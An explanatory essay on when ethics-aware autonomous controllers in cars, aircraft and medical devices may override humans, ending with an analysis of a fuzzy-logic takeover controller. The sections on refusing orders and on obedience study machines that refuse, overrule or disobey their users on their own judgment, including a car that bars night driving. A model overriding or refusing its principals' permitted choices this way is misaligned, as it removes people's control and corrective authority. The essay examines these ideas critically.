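# Should ethics-aware autonomous systems be trusted to take control from humans, and what does accountability add?

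## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Many cars, aircraft and medical devices carry systems that can take control from the person operating them. To prevent accidents, these systems act on physical measurements such as speed, altitude or blood glucose. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how to give machines moral principles, have proposed ethics-aware controllers, which would also weigh moral considerations, such as respect for a driver's own choices, before overriding anyone. The proposal matters most in safety-critical settings, where a wrong action or a failure to act can kill or seriously injure people. When should such a controller take over in these settings, and what would justify people's trust in it?

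A driver is travelling at 50 miles per hour on a multi-lane highway. Her car is drifting towards the edge of its lane while the gap to the vehicle ahead closes. Three sensors track the distance to that vehicle, the car's position in the lane and its speed. The car's software can leave her to correct the drift, or it can take control. *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over control?* (Narayanan, 2019), which this example follows, separates an engineering problem from a moral one. The engineering problem is to find the readings of distance, lane position and speed at which the car should take control to prevent a crash or make it less severe. The moral problem is to decide when taking control is acceptable, which may depend on the driver's autonomy as well as the danger.

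The moral problem includes three questions: whether the machine is justified in taking control, whether people can reasonably trust it to do so, and whether anyone is accountable if the takeover goes wrong. Discussions of autonomous machines often treat these as one question.

Whether the system is justified in taking control depends on how likely a crash is at that moment, how bad it would be, whether the driver has already begun to correct, and what would be lost by overriding her. Leaving her in control needs a justification too. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 proposed or working ethical machines, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension.

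Trust concerns what people can expect of the system before any particular drive. A car might do the right thing by luck, braking for an obstacle that a faulty sensor falsely detects just as its driver falls asleep. The braking saved her, but nobody had good reason to trust that car. People might also have good reason to trust a controller with a long clean record, and it could still wrongly pull a driver back into her lane when she was leaving it on purpose to avoid debris. Even proven competence does not settle whether a machine should make the decision. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), gives the example of a robot that is fully able to choose a person's next meal. She would probably still prefer to choose it herself, and Moor thinks she would be justified.

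Accountability can vary independently of how good a system is. A manufacturer might compensate every victim of a poor system, and nobody might be obliged to explain the one fatal error that a very good system makes in years of use. The least settled part of the subject is whether that missing explanation is itself a reason to withhold trust from the good system.

### Takeover, hand-back and replacement

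In a takeover, the machine takes control from a human, with or without the human's agreement. In a hand-back, it returns that control. In a replacement, the machine has control from the start and no human is expected to intervene.

Cars on European roads already take control from their drivers routinely. According to Autovista24's *What is the General Safety Regulation?*, every new car sold in the EU since July 2024 has needed an emergency lane-keeping system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) sets the technical rules. The system must work at least between 70 and 130 km/h, which includes the speed of about 80 km/h in the opening scene. It warns a driver who is unintentionally leaving the lane, then corrects the car's path by steering or by braking individual wheels. She can override it by turning the steering wheel, which must not take more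 than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. If she doesn't, the correction ends after a limited time and she carries on driving, so the car can take control and return it within seconds.

Takeovers can last longer in aviation. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots aboard lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Garmin's Autoland, which can fly and land an aircraft in an emergency without human help, switched itself on, selected an airport near Denver and landed there. Its automatic radio message reported pilot incapacitation, but both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, according to the operator's statement in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. The pilots had not agreed to the takeover when it began, but they chose not to switch Autoland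 off because they faced ice, cloud, mountains and a fault they could not explain.

Unlike Autoland, which kept control to the runway, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter returns control to the pilot in flight. According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and prompts the pilot to act if a crash is coming. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a steep climb and returns control once the path is safe.

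The insulin pump is a less dramatic medical example. Too much insulin can lower a diabetic patient's blood glucose dangerously, and the US device regulator, the FDA (2015), approved a Medtronic pump that can suspend delivery automatically. The patient chooses the dose, and the pump can stop it. Newer software also restarts delivery, which in effect hands control back to the patient, because the interrupted dosing programme applies again.

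Replacement is rarer than takeover. The driverless taxi is the clear example on the road. Autoland comes close when a lone pilot has collapsed and no passenger can fly, but a person was flying at the start, so it is still a takeover, though control is never handed back. In medicine, the nearest example may be the pump software described in Innolitics' *SmartGuard technology; Predictive Low Glucose technology*, a summary of a device filing. The software adjusts the steady background dose and gives correction doses without being told to. It is not a full replacement, because patients still operate the pump and must be trained before using it.

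The two kinds of control raise different moral issues. A driverless taxi has no driver to override, so respect for a driver's autonomy, which weighs heavily in the opening scene, hardly arises. Handing control back raises further problems. Narayanan asks when the car should do this after dealing with the danger, including when the driver makes no move to take over. Returning control respects the driver's autonomy, but it could also leave someone who is asleep in charge of the car.

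### Levels of driving automation

Public discussion of self-driving cars usually refers to the six levels, from 0 to 5, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Only Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter much for questions of control, and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes them in plain language in *Levels of Automation*.

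At Level 2 the system both steers and controls speed, but the human is still driving and must supervise it constantly. At Level 3 the system handles all aspects of driving, and the human must be available to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system needs no human driver but works only within set conditions, such as a limited service area. SAE International (2021) gives the local driverless taxi as its example of Level 4 and notes that such a vehicle may have no pedals or steering wheel.

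Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the driver or the system must respond when something goes wrong. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, says that in rare situations a Level 3 system might not ask the driver to take over, whereas a Level 4 system can handle the same situations on its own. Level 3 therefore depends on a person who has stopped driving but must be ready to start again.

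The levels show who is supposed to be driving, but they are a poor guide to how far a machine can override a person. SAE International applies them only to systems that do some or all of the driving on a sustained basis. It leaves out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. NHTSA places emergency interventions at Level 0, the bottom of its scale. A car that takes the wheel from its driver, as in the opening scene, may therefore count as having no driving automation, while a Level 4 taxi that never overrides anyone ranks near the top.

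The levels also describe roles rather than behaviour. SAE International makes clear that a driver who stops watching the road while Level 1 cruise control is running still has the role of driver, even though she is neglecting it.

### What makes a controller ethics-aware

An ethics-aware controller is a control system that chooses its actions based on an explicit representation of moral considerations as well as its control goals. In the opening scene, the control goals might be to stay in the lane and keep a safe distance. The moral considerations might be the harm a crash would do and the driver's claim to drive for herself. The definition requires that these considerations be part of the controller's reasoning and that changing them could change what the car does.

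This is close to what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent, a machine that can identify and process ethical information about a situation and work out what it should do. He contrasts it with an implicit ethical agent, whose designers have built ethical concerns, typically safety or security, into the way it works. His examples include devices that warn pilots when they are near the ground, and Tolmeijer and colleagues add the aircraft autopilot. A controller that is merely safe is also an implicit ethical agent, even if it behaves very well, because its designers did the moral reasoning in advance.

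Emergency lane-keeping shows how much moral thinking can go into a controller of this kind. The European Commission requires manufacturers to minimise interventions when the driver means to change course. When the car crosses a dashed line, it requires only a warning, not a steering correction, because drivers may lawfully cross such lines and current technology struggles to tell whether they intend to. The Commission's stated reason for limiting interventions is practical, since needless ones might lead drivers to switch the system off and lose its protection, but the limits could also be read as respect for the driver's autonomy. Officials and engineers struck this balance in advance. The car checks for signs of intention and applies their rules, without assigning autonomy a value that it could weigh against danger.

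The line is not perfectly sharp, because a variable recording the driver's intention arguably represents something morally relevant. But a controller can respond to a morally relevant fact without representing why it matters, just as a thermostat responds to cold without representing comfort.

Narayanan uses a separate term, ethical design, for methods that bring human values into the design and development of a system. He cites a programme from the engineering body IEEE based on principles such as human rights, accountability and transparency. A company could follow such a method carefully and still produce a lane-keeping system with no moral content in its software, or it could write moral rules into a controller without considering the people it will affect.

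The moral agent in the full sense is at the far end. Moor reserves this category for beings with consciousness, intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things) and free will, and his main example is normal adult humans. Tolmeijer and colleagues report a similar definition from the philosopher Kenneth Himma. He holds that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. An ethics-aware controller needs none of this, and "aware" does not imply that the machine has experiences.

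A controller can be ethics-aware and still have bad ethics. Moor observes that Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to allow harm through inaction, could lead a robot to interfere with many of our plans, since most plans involve some risk. A car that followed only this law would be ethics-aware, but it would hardly let anyone drive because driving is risky.

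### Trust, accountability and related terms

Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work, with no moral claim on it. A driver relies on her brakes, and if they fail she may be hurt, but they have not wronged her. Trust goes beyond reliance because it means accepting vulnerability to another in the expectation that it will do what it is committed or obliged to do. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be trusted in this sense. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of the people and organisations behind it, that make trust in it well placed. People may trust a car more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. Developers can try to reduce this mismatch with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

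Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An accountability channel is a working route for enforcing that relation, such as a lawsuit, a licence condition or an accident inquiry. Some philosophers, including Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, use the word differently. In their definition, quoted by Tolmeijer and colleagues, an agent is morally accountable for something if it is the source of that thing and the thing is open to moral judgement. A car could meet that standard without answering to any forum, but it could not meet their stricter standard for responsibility, which requires the right intentional states.

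Most people use "responsibility" for a harm to mean that others can fairly blame a person for it, given what that person knew and could control. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame. Suppose the car in the opening scene steers back into its lane and hits a motorcyclist. A court might find the manufacturer liable even if no engineer was careless. If no person can fairly be held responsible, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. One proposed safeguard is meaningful human control, which requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its actions trace back to a person who understands both the system and their own responsibility.

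Official language does not always distinguish these ideas. When NHTSA describes a Level 4 system as "fully responsible for driving tasks", it means that the system does the driving. It is not saying who must pay or take the blame after a crash.

### What existing systems can show

Most deployed systems that take control have no publicly known explicit ethical component. The published accounts describe physical triggers. Lane-keeping depends on lane markings, speed and signs of the driver's intention. The F-16 system compares the flight path with terrain, while Autoland starts when someone presses a button or when it detects a loss of pressure or an incapacitated pilot. The insulin software works from glucose readings. Developers do not publish everything, so these systems could have a hidden moral component, but nothing in the accounts suggests one. The machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues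 surveyed do have explicit ethics, but the survey included unbuilt designs if their descriptions were detailed enough to implement. Narayanan tested his fuzzy-logic car controller in simulation.

Evidence from deployed systems can therefore show whether machine takeovers prevent deaths, how people respond when they lose control, and what happens afterwards to those who built the system, but not that explicit moral reasoning makes a takeover better, because these systems apparently do none.

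In Narayanan's account of a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a tractor-trailer because the system had not distinguished the trailer's white side from a bright sky. A rule against killing people would not have prevented the crash, because the car had not detected the trailer. Yet Narayanan suggests that early fatal crashes involving partly automated cars, including this one, may have happened because the cars had no ethical component and so followed their instructions blindly.

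## When a machine is justified in taking control from a human

Giving a car an ethical component, as Narayanan proposes, requires some account of when the car ought to take control. The case for takeover has four premises:

1. The human is about to cause serious harm.
2. The machine is more likely than the human to avoid that harm.
3. There is no time to ask the human.
4. The harm averted outweighs the wrong of overriding a person.

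If all four hold, the case for takeover is strong. But any of them can fail, and the machine may have no way to detect it.

### Testing the premises

The claim that a human is about to cause serious harm is a prediction that depends partly on the person's intentions. A 2021 US law directs regulators to require that new cars detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving, though regulators have not yet issued the rule. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* recounts an example from one opponent, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie, in which a mother swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and her car wrongly classifies her as impaired and shuts itself off.

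The F-16's ground-collision system reduces this problem by waiting. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, explain that it manoeuvres only after a human pilot would have done so. A pilot who meant to pull up would already have pulled up, so inaction is good evidence that the pilot is unconscious or has not noticed the ground. Waiting leaves a smaller margin for error. The method is also harder to apply on the road, because pilots almost never intend to hit the ground, whereas drivers often leave a lane or brake late on purpose.

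Average safety records do not settle whether the machine is more likely than the driver to avoid the harm, because that depends on the particular driver, machine and moment. The driver may see something the machine has missed. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied recordings of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems on real roads. They examined 323 safety-critical cases in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of these, the video showed a vehicle that was missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded data. The recordings do not show which component was at fault, and the factory system may have held better information internally, but a machine that has not detected the vehicle ahead should not overrule a driver who has.

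The machine also needs a safe action to take. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, notes that keeping a car from starting a trip is probably an effective response to a drunk driver. Once the car is moving, the options are worse, and stopping in its lane could create new dangers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, similarly points out that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing or bearing a load. So even when a drunk driver is very dangerous, the machine may have no safer alternative.

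A machine may be justified in taking control without asking when there is no time to get a reliable answer from the human. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to respond when an automated car asks them to take over, so there is no time to ask if a crash is two seconds away. If there is more time, the machine should warn first, as emergency lane-keeping systems must. A drunk driver can say at once that she is fine, but her answer is unreliable. People can also consent in advance by agreeing to a system when they buy the car, but someone who borrows the car has not given that consent.

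### How false alarms change the balance

Weighing the harm averted against the wrong of overriding someone requires knowing how often the machine will be mistaken. Suppose, hypothetically, that danger is present in 1 of every 10,000 moments of driving, and that a detector catches 99% of dangers and gives false alarms in 0.1% of safe moments.

In a million moments, 100 are dangerous and 999,900 are safe. The detector catches 99 of the dangerous ones and raises about 1,000 false alarms. If the car takes control at every alarm, it does so about 1,099 times, and only 9% of those takeovers respond to a real danger.

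Let *p* be the share of takeovers that respond to a real danger, *H* the harm that such a takeover prevents, and *C* the harm that a needless one causes. Taking control does more good than harm when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*. If *p* is 9%, *H* must be more than ten times *C*.

A detector that missed nothing would raise the share of justified takeovers only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting false alarms to 0.01% of safe moments would raise it to about 50%. The rarity of danger matters just as much. If danger were present in only 1 of 100,000 moments, about 1% of takeovers would respond to a real danger, and the harm averted by a correct takeover would have to be about 100 times the harm caused by a mistaken one to justify taking control.

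A ratio of ten is easy to meet if a takeover saves a life and a needless one only annoys the driver. But the harm averted is smaller than the harm of a crash, because the driver might have avoided the crash herself. Suppose she would have avoided half of such crashes and the machine avoids 90%. The takeover then averts only 40% of the harm, so a crash must be about 25 times as bad as a needless takeover to meet the ratio. Needless takeovers can also do serious harm. A car that brakes for no reason on a motorway can cause a collision, and in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software acting on false sensor readings pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts.

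As with lane-keeping, needless interventions can lead people to switch the system off. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which a pilot predicted that a single mistake by an automatic ground-collision system would probably be enough to get it switched off. The F-16 system's designers ranked its main purpose last among its requirements: "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions".

Brief, reversible takeovers are easier to justify because they do little harm when they are mistaken. If a driver can cancel a lane correction with light pressure on the wheel, a fairly weak suspicion of danger can justify it. A system that keeps control until the vehicle has stopped or landed needs much stronger evidence.

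The US law on impaired drivers raises this problem on a national scale. NHTSA puts the number of driving trips in the United States at 227 billion a year and cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or roughly one in 1,800 trips. On those figures, a detector that is right 99.9% of the time about both sober and impaired drivers would stop about 127 million impaired trips and 227 million sober ones, so only 36% of the trips it stopped would involve an impaired driver.

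NHTSA's own estimate is lower. It says 99.9% accuracy could produce millions to tens of millions of errors a year, including missed impaired drivers, but it does not show the calculation. It also knows of no technology whose makers claim close to that accuracy. According to The Independent, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation told regulators that even one false positive in 10,000 trips could stop thousands of sober drivers each day.

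The law could still be justified despite these errors. Crashes involving a driver over the alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30% of all US road deaths. If the imagined detector prevented all of these deaths, which is optimistic, it would block about 18,000 sober trips for each life saved. Whether that is worth it depends on the consequences of a blocked trip, which could be an hour's delay or a failure to reach a hospital.

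### Risk to the driver and risk to others

It also matters whose lives the takeover saves. In January 2019, a driver with almost four times the legal blood alcohol limit crashed into a family's car in Lexington, Kentucky. Rana Abbas Taylor lost her sister, her brother-in-law, a nephew and two nieces, none of whom had a say in the risk the driver was taking. She has since campaigned for the law, which carries the family's name.

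Many liberal philosophers accept the harm principle, which holds that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. On this view, the case for overriding a drunk driver in traffic is far stronger than the case for overriding someone who endangers only herself. The article *Need for speed?* argues on similar grounds that, with few exceptions, the law should require vehicles to have a device that makes speeding impossible. Its core argument appeals to the harm that users of a product do to others by using it illegally.

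Machines that protect only their users need a different justification. For an insulin pump that suspends a dose, which mainly protects the patient, the main justification is consent, because the patient has trained with the device and chosen to wear it. A driver who falls asleep on an empty road has not chosen the danger, and a car that steers her back into her lane is almost certainly doing what she would want. Taking control is hardest to justify when someone understands the risk, accepts it and endangers nobody else. Overriding that person is paternalism in the full sense, and preventing injury does not obviously justify it.

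Risks on the road usually fall on both the driver and other people. A car drifting out of its lane endangers its driver, her passengers and whoever is in the next lane. Risk to others strengthens the case for taking control, but it also limits what the machine may do afterwards. If the car swerves to save its driver and hits a motorcyclist, it has moved the danger from someone who chose to drive that car to someone who had no part in the decision. A calculation that adds up harms without recording who bears them would leave out this transfer of risk.

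### Refusing an order

A machine can also override a person by refusing an order. Refusing is usually milder than seizing the controls, but it raises the same question of who should decide. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine should sometimes refuse, that it must give reasons when it does, and that the user should be able to overrule it in certain cases. Theirs is a position paper, so they have not built or tested such a machine.

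In their scheme, the machine runs up to four checks on an order. It asks whether the task is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it breaks legal, ethical or social norms, and finally whether it is an efficient use of the machine. Running every check on every order would be slow, so the machine does this only when something about the order gives cause for concern. The reason for a refusal determines whether the user may override it:

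| Reason for refusing | May the user override? |
|---|---|
| Task is not feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical | Yes |
| Antisocial | Yes |
| Illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

Anyone who overrides the machine's refusal must have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. If the machine refused on legal, ethical or social grounds, the user must also go through a structured dialogue with it.

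Slavkovik and colleagues test their view on a case in which a medical robot refuses to carry out a risky procedure that a surgeon considers necessary. They conclude that people should be able to override refusals meant to protect the person giving the order. But here the person in danger is the patient, and if the patient counts as part of the environment, the table forbids the override. The answer ought to depend on whether the patient has consented, which the table leaves out. If the patient understands the risk and has agreed to it, the surgeon's override carries out the patient's choice. The surgeon's acceptance of liability cannot replace that consent, because it affects only who must pay if the operation goes wrong.

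The ban on overrides works better for bystanders. An operator might order an industrial robot to make a movement that could injure people working nearby. Those workers cannot consent to the risk or override the robot as the operator can, so the robot's refusal should stand. But taken literally, the rule forbids too much, because every car journey puts somebody at some risk. If a passenger is having a heart attack, a tiny chance of hitting a cyclist should not prevent the car from taking the fastest route to hospital. Slavkovik and colleagues say that the machine must weigh competing risks according to context, which suggests that the flat "no" in their table needs a risk threshold.

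The table also sorts refusals by type of reason, with too little regard for who gets hurt. One of the paper's examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is wrong. Because this refusal is ethical, the user may override it, even though the victims are strangers who have not consented.

Slavkovik and colleagues reason that even autonomous machines are tools that extend a person's will, so a user who understands that she is breaking a rule and accepts liability for it should be able to override an "illegal" refusal. Their example is a passenger who orders a taxi to make an illegal U-turn because she needs to get to hospital. Lawmakers write traffic rules for ordinary circumstances, and a court can later decide whether hers were exceptional. An order reaches the legal check only after passing the safety check, so the override should cover only illegal acts that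 the machine has found safe. Dangerous speeding would fail the safety check, and the driver could not override that refusal.

The rule still permits overrides outside emergencies. In a second U-turn example, the passenger wants to save time and argues that the street is empty and has no cameras. The taxi refuses, but under the table she could overrule it. She would need an emergency to make the taxi drive off-road and damage itself, so the rule protects the company's property more strongly than it protects the law. The required dialogue might discourage frivolous overrides, but it would also delay the passenger who urgently needs a hospital. Accepting liability may mean little if a passenger cannot pay, and courts would have to decide whether she can take on the company's liability in this way.

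### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

Slavkovik and colleagues leave open how often a machine will be right when it disagrees with a person. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this mathematically in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot can obey or do something else. Each action has measurable features, which for a car might include speed and distance from the lane edge. The human gives each feature a weight, and the value of an action is the weighted sum of its features. The human knows the weights and the robot does not, but both want to maximize the value.

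The human sometimes orders the wrong action. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(*Q*/*β*), where *Q* is the action's value and *β* measures how error-prone she is. When *β* is near zero, she almost always orders the best action, and when *β* is very large, she chooses almost at random.

Suppose, for example, that *β* is 2 and she must choose between an action worth 2 and one worth 0. Under the formula, she orders the better one about 73% of the time, so an obedient robot achieves an average value of about 1.46. A robot that had learned her weights would always take the better action and achieve 2. Milli and colleagues call the difference, here 0.54, the autonomy advantage. It comes from disobeying the 27% of orders that are mistakes.

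They prove that the best possible robot, which acts on its average estimate of the weights given all the orders so far, never does worse in expectation than an obedient one. The two behave identically only if the human never makes a mistake. They also prove that any robot whose estimate settles on the true weights will end up obeying only the orders that are best for her. If the human is error-prone, the robot's eventual advantage over an obedient one is larger, but it takes longer to reach because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

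These results assume that the robot has the right list of features. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot missing some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than a blindly obedient one.

A car that takes control from its driver can cause serious harm if its model is missing a relevant feature. If the model includes only lane position, speed and the gap ahead, a driver who leaves her lane to avoid debris appears to be making a mistake, so the car corrects her steering and sends her into the debris. Watching her for longer would not solve the problem, because the weights on those three features cannot represent debris.

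Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and tests its own model. After each order, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If its list of features is complete, a robot using their estimation method should nearly always agree with the human at this stage. Frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing, and the robot should then keep obeying. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. They conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

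The theorem supports a narrower range of takeovers than it first appears to. The robot in the model serves the preferences of the person giving the orders. If a reckless driver cares more about speed than about pedestrians, a car that inferred her preferences correctly would help her speed. The result justifies correcting what a person would herself consider mistakes, but protecting other people needs the separate argument from harm. The model also counts overriding someone as a drawback only if her wish to be in control is among the features. And it relies on repeated orders, whereas a driver may face a deadly emergency only once.

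### Handing control back

Once a takeover has removed the danger, much of its justification disappears. If the machine keeps control, it is overriding the person again and needs a new reason. Returning control also needs a reason, because a driver may be asleep or drunk. But the machine often has time to ask before handing back control, which it doesn't have in most takeovers. For example, a car holding its lane on a clear road can ask the driver whether she is ready and wait for a response.

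How soon the machine should return control also depends on why it took control. If the driver was briefly distracted, it should return control quickly. If the driver is the danger, the reason for the takeover lasts until she is fit to drive. In examples from Milli and colleagues, a car should give way to an owner who wants to take over because it is going too fast in snow, but refuse a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

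Slavkovik and colleagues describe a more troubling possibility, a car that does not let people drive at night because too many night-time accidents have happened after humans took control. The car would base its decision on past accidents rather than the driver's current condition, so it would stop many people who could have driven home safely.

Researchers have measured how long drivers need to resume control, mostly in simulators. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each driver at Delft University of Technology went through nine takeovers, which combined three levels of traffic, up to 20 vehicles per kilometre, with three versions of a memory task. The request to take over came at random between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started, and drivers had to drop the memory task at once.

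Other experiments vary the length of the warning. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) recruited 42 people, excluded five, and gave warnings of 4, 8 or 12 seconds with a visible countdown. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) used warnings of 4 to 10 seconds and cites earlier evidence that each extra second of warning lengthens the takeover by only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. If so, most of the extra time remains as a safety margin.

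The review by Liang and colleagues, which covers 100 articles, shows that takeover time, measured from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, varies widely. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 50 miles per hour, a car travels about 60 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 440 metres in 19.79. Results also differ between simulators and real cars, where 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds.

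Traffic and the driver's activity also affect how long a takeover takes. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment in which younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. In another, people who had been reading took 3.61 seconds if they were younger and 4.33 if they were older, although other researchers found no difference by age. Some people take far longer when nothing is urgent, and in one study that Wang and Zhou cite, such takeovers lasted between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

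A warning long enough for the average driver would therefore be too short for many others. But if the warning comes very early, drivers may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues recommend that the car predict how long each driver will need in the current conditions and add a buffer. They consider this approach promising but say it needs further research.

A driver may not yet have the situation under control when she first touches the brake. Wang and Zhou's recordings cover 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. In 2,031 of the takeovers they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the driver took control than in the five seconds before. The conflict typically took about two seconds to resolve, and they estimate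 that about a quarter of conflicts lasted longer than five.

These drivers mostly chose when to take over, and they may have stepped in because the danger was already growing. The study also does not compare these takeovers with what would have happened if the system had kept control, so it does not show that the handover caused the danger. It does support keeping emergency braking and similar protection active for several seconds after control returns to the driver.

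The simulator experiments involve people who are awake and expecting a request, so they reveal little about a driver who does not respond. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention offers limited protection when people lack the information or time to act. A car that returns control on a fixed schedule, whether or not the driver responds, would put her and others at risk. If she still does not respond, the car should look for somewhere to stop out of traffic and keep control for as long as it can drive safely.

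## How an ethics-aware controller decides to take over

A controller that weighs a driver's autonomy against danger must turn sensor readings into a moral judgment. Narayanan published an early design in 2019 for the drifting car in the opening scene. He built it in MATLAB, an engineering program, ran it only in simulation, and chose its settings for demonstration. He published those settings, so anyone can calculate what the controller would do in a given situation.

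The design has three parts. A "right/wrong" reasoner represents the duty to take control when the situation is dangerous. A "good/bad" reasoner is supposed to represent what taking control does to the driver's autonomy. A controller then combines their scores into one. Narayanan links the right/wrong reasoner to deontology, which judges actions by duties, and the good/bad reasoner to consequentialism, which judges them by results. He links the combining controller to virtue ethics, reasoning that a good controller takes both into account.

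### Grading the readings

Both reasoners use the same three inputs: distance to the vehicle ahead, position in the lane and speed. The distance and lane readings run from 1 to 10, and higher numbers mean more risk. A distance reading of 8 means the car is dangerously close to the one ahead, and a high lane reading means it is near the edge of its lane. Speed is in miles per hour.

The controller grades these readings with fuzzy logic, which gives each reading a degree of membership in a category, from 0 to 1, where ordinary logic would need a cut-off above which a speed is risky. In Narayanan's settings, the "high risk" membership of speed is 0 up to 40 mph and rises steadily to 1 at 80 mph. At 75 mph it is (75 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 0.875. The "low risk" membership falls over the same range, so at 75 mph it is 0.125.

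High-risk membership rises from 0 to 1 between readings of 5 and 6 for distance, and between 7 and 8 for lane position. Low-risk membership for lane position stays at 1 until 8 and reaches 0 at 9. A lane reading of exactly 8 is therefore both fully low-risk and fully high-risk. Fuzzy categories can overlap, but the meaning of this overlap is unclear.

Each reasoner has two rules. In the right/wrong reasoner, taking control is right if distance, lane and speed are all high-risk, and wrong if all three are low-risk. The good/bad reasoner uses the same conditions to decide whether taking control is good or bad.

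A rule's strength depends on how fully its conditions hold. When conditions are joined by "and", the controller uses the smallest membership value as the rule's strength. *Fuzzy Controllers*, a guide from the software company NI, also describes this standard method. If distance and lane are high-risk to degree 1 and speed to degree 0.875, the takeover rule fires at strength 0.875. If any of the three has a high-risk membership of 0, the rule does not fire.

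### From two rules to one number

Each conclusion, such as "taking control is right", has its own curve on a scale from 1 to 10. According to MathWorks' documentation, MATLAB's fuzzy-logic function *evalfis* applies each rule's strength to its output curve, combines the resulting shapes and reduces them to a single number. In Narayanan's controller, a rule with a strength of 0.875 cuts off its curve at that height. The output is the centroid of the combined shape, the point on the scale where the shape would balance if it were cut from card.

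The combining controller works in the same way, favouring takeover if taking control is both right and good, and opposing it if taking control is both wrong and bad. Narayanan treats a final score below 5 as no reason to take over, a score from 5 to just under 6 as a "grey" state, and 6 or more as favouring takeover.

The examples below apply his published settings, but the calculations are not in his paper.

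| Situation (distance, lane, speed) | Takeover rule fires at | Opposing rule fires at | Right/wrong score | Good/bad score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk throughout (2, 2, 30 mph) | 0 | 1 | 4.78 | 3.57 | 4.67 |
| Close and near lane edge (8, 9, 75 mph) | 0.875 | 0 | 7.65 | 6.87 | 6.47 |
| The same, but slower (8, 9, 50 mph) | 0.25 | 0 | 7.35 | 6.46 | 6.44 |
| Closer still, but centred in lane (9, 3, 75 mph) | 0 | 0 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 |

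The controller favours takeover when the car is close to the vehicle ahead and near the edge of its lane. When the car is even closer but centred in its lane, neither the takeover rule nor the opposing rule fires, so the controller gives no verdict even if the driver is about to hit the vehicle ahead. The lane reading of 3 has a high-risk membership of 0, which blocks the takeover rule, and the dangerous distance blocks the opposing rule.

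The score of 5.5 in that case is a software default. A discussion on MathWorks' support site, *No rules fired for Output 1*, shows that when no rule applies, MATLAB returns the middle of the output range, which is 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Both reasoners pass this number on, and the combining controller then rates the arguments for and against takeover as equally strong. The controller had no rule for the situation, but a reader who saw only the final score might think it had weighed the driver's autonomy against the danger and found them balanced.

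Three inputs with two risk levels each give eight combinations, and Narayanan's rules cover only two of them. The categories overlap, which extends the rules' coverage a little, but if every combination of readings were equally likely, about half would trigger neither rule.

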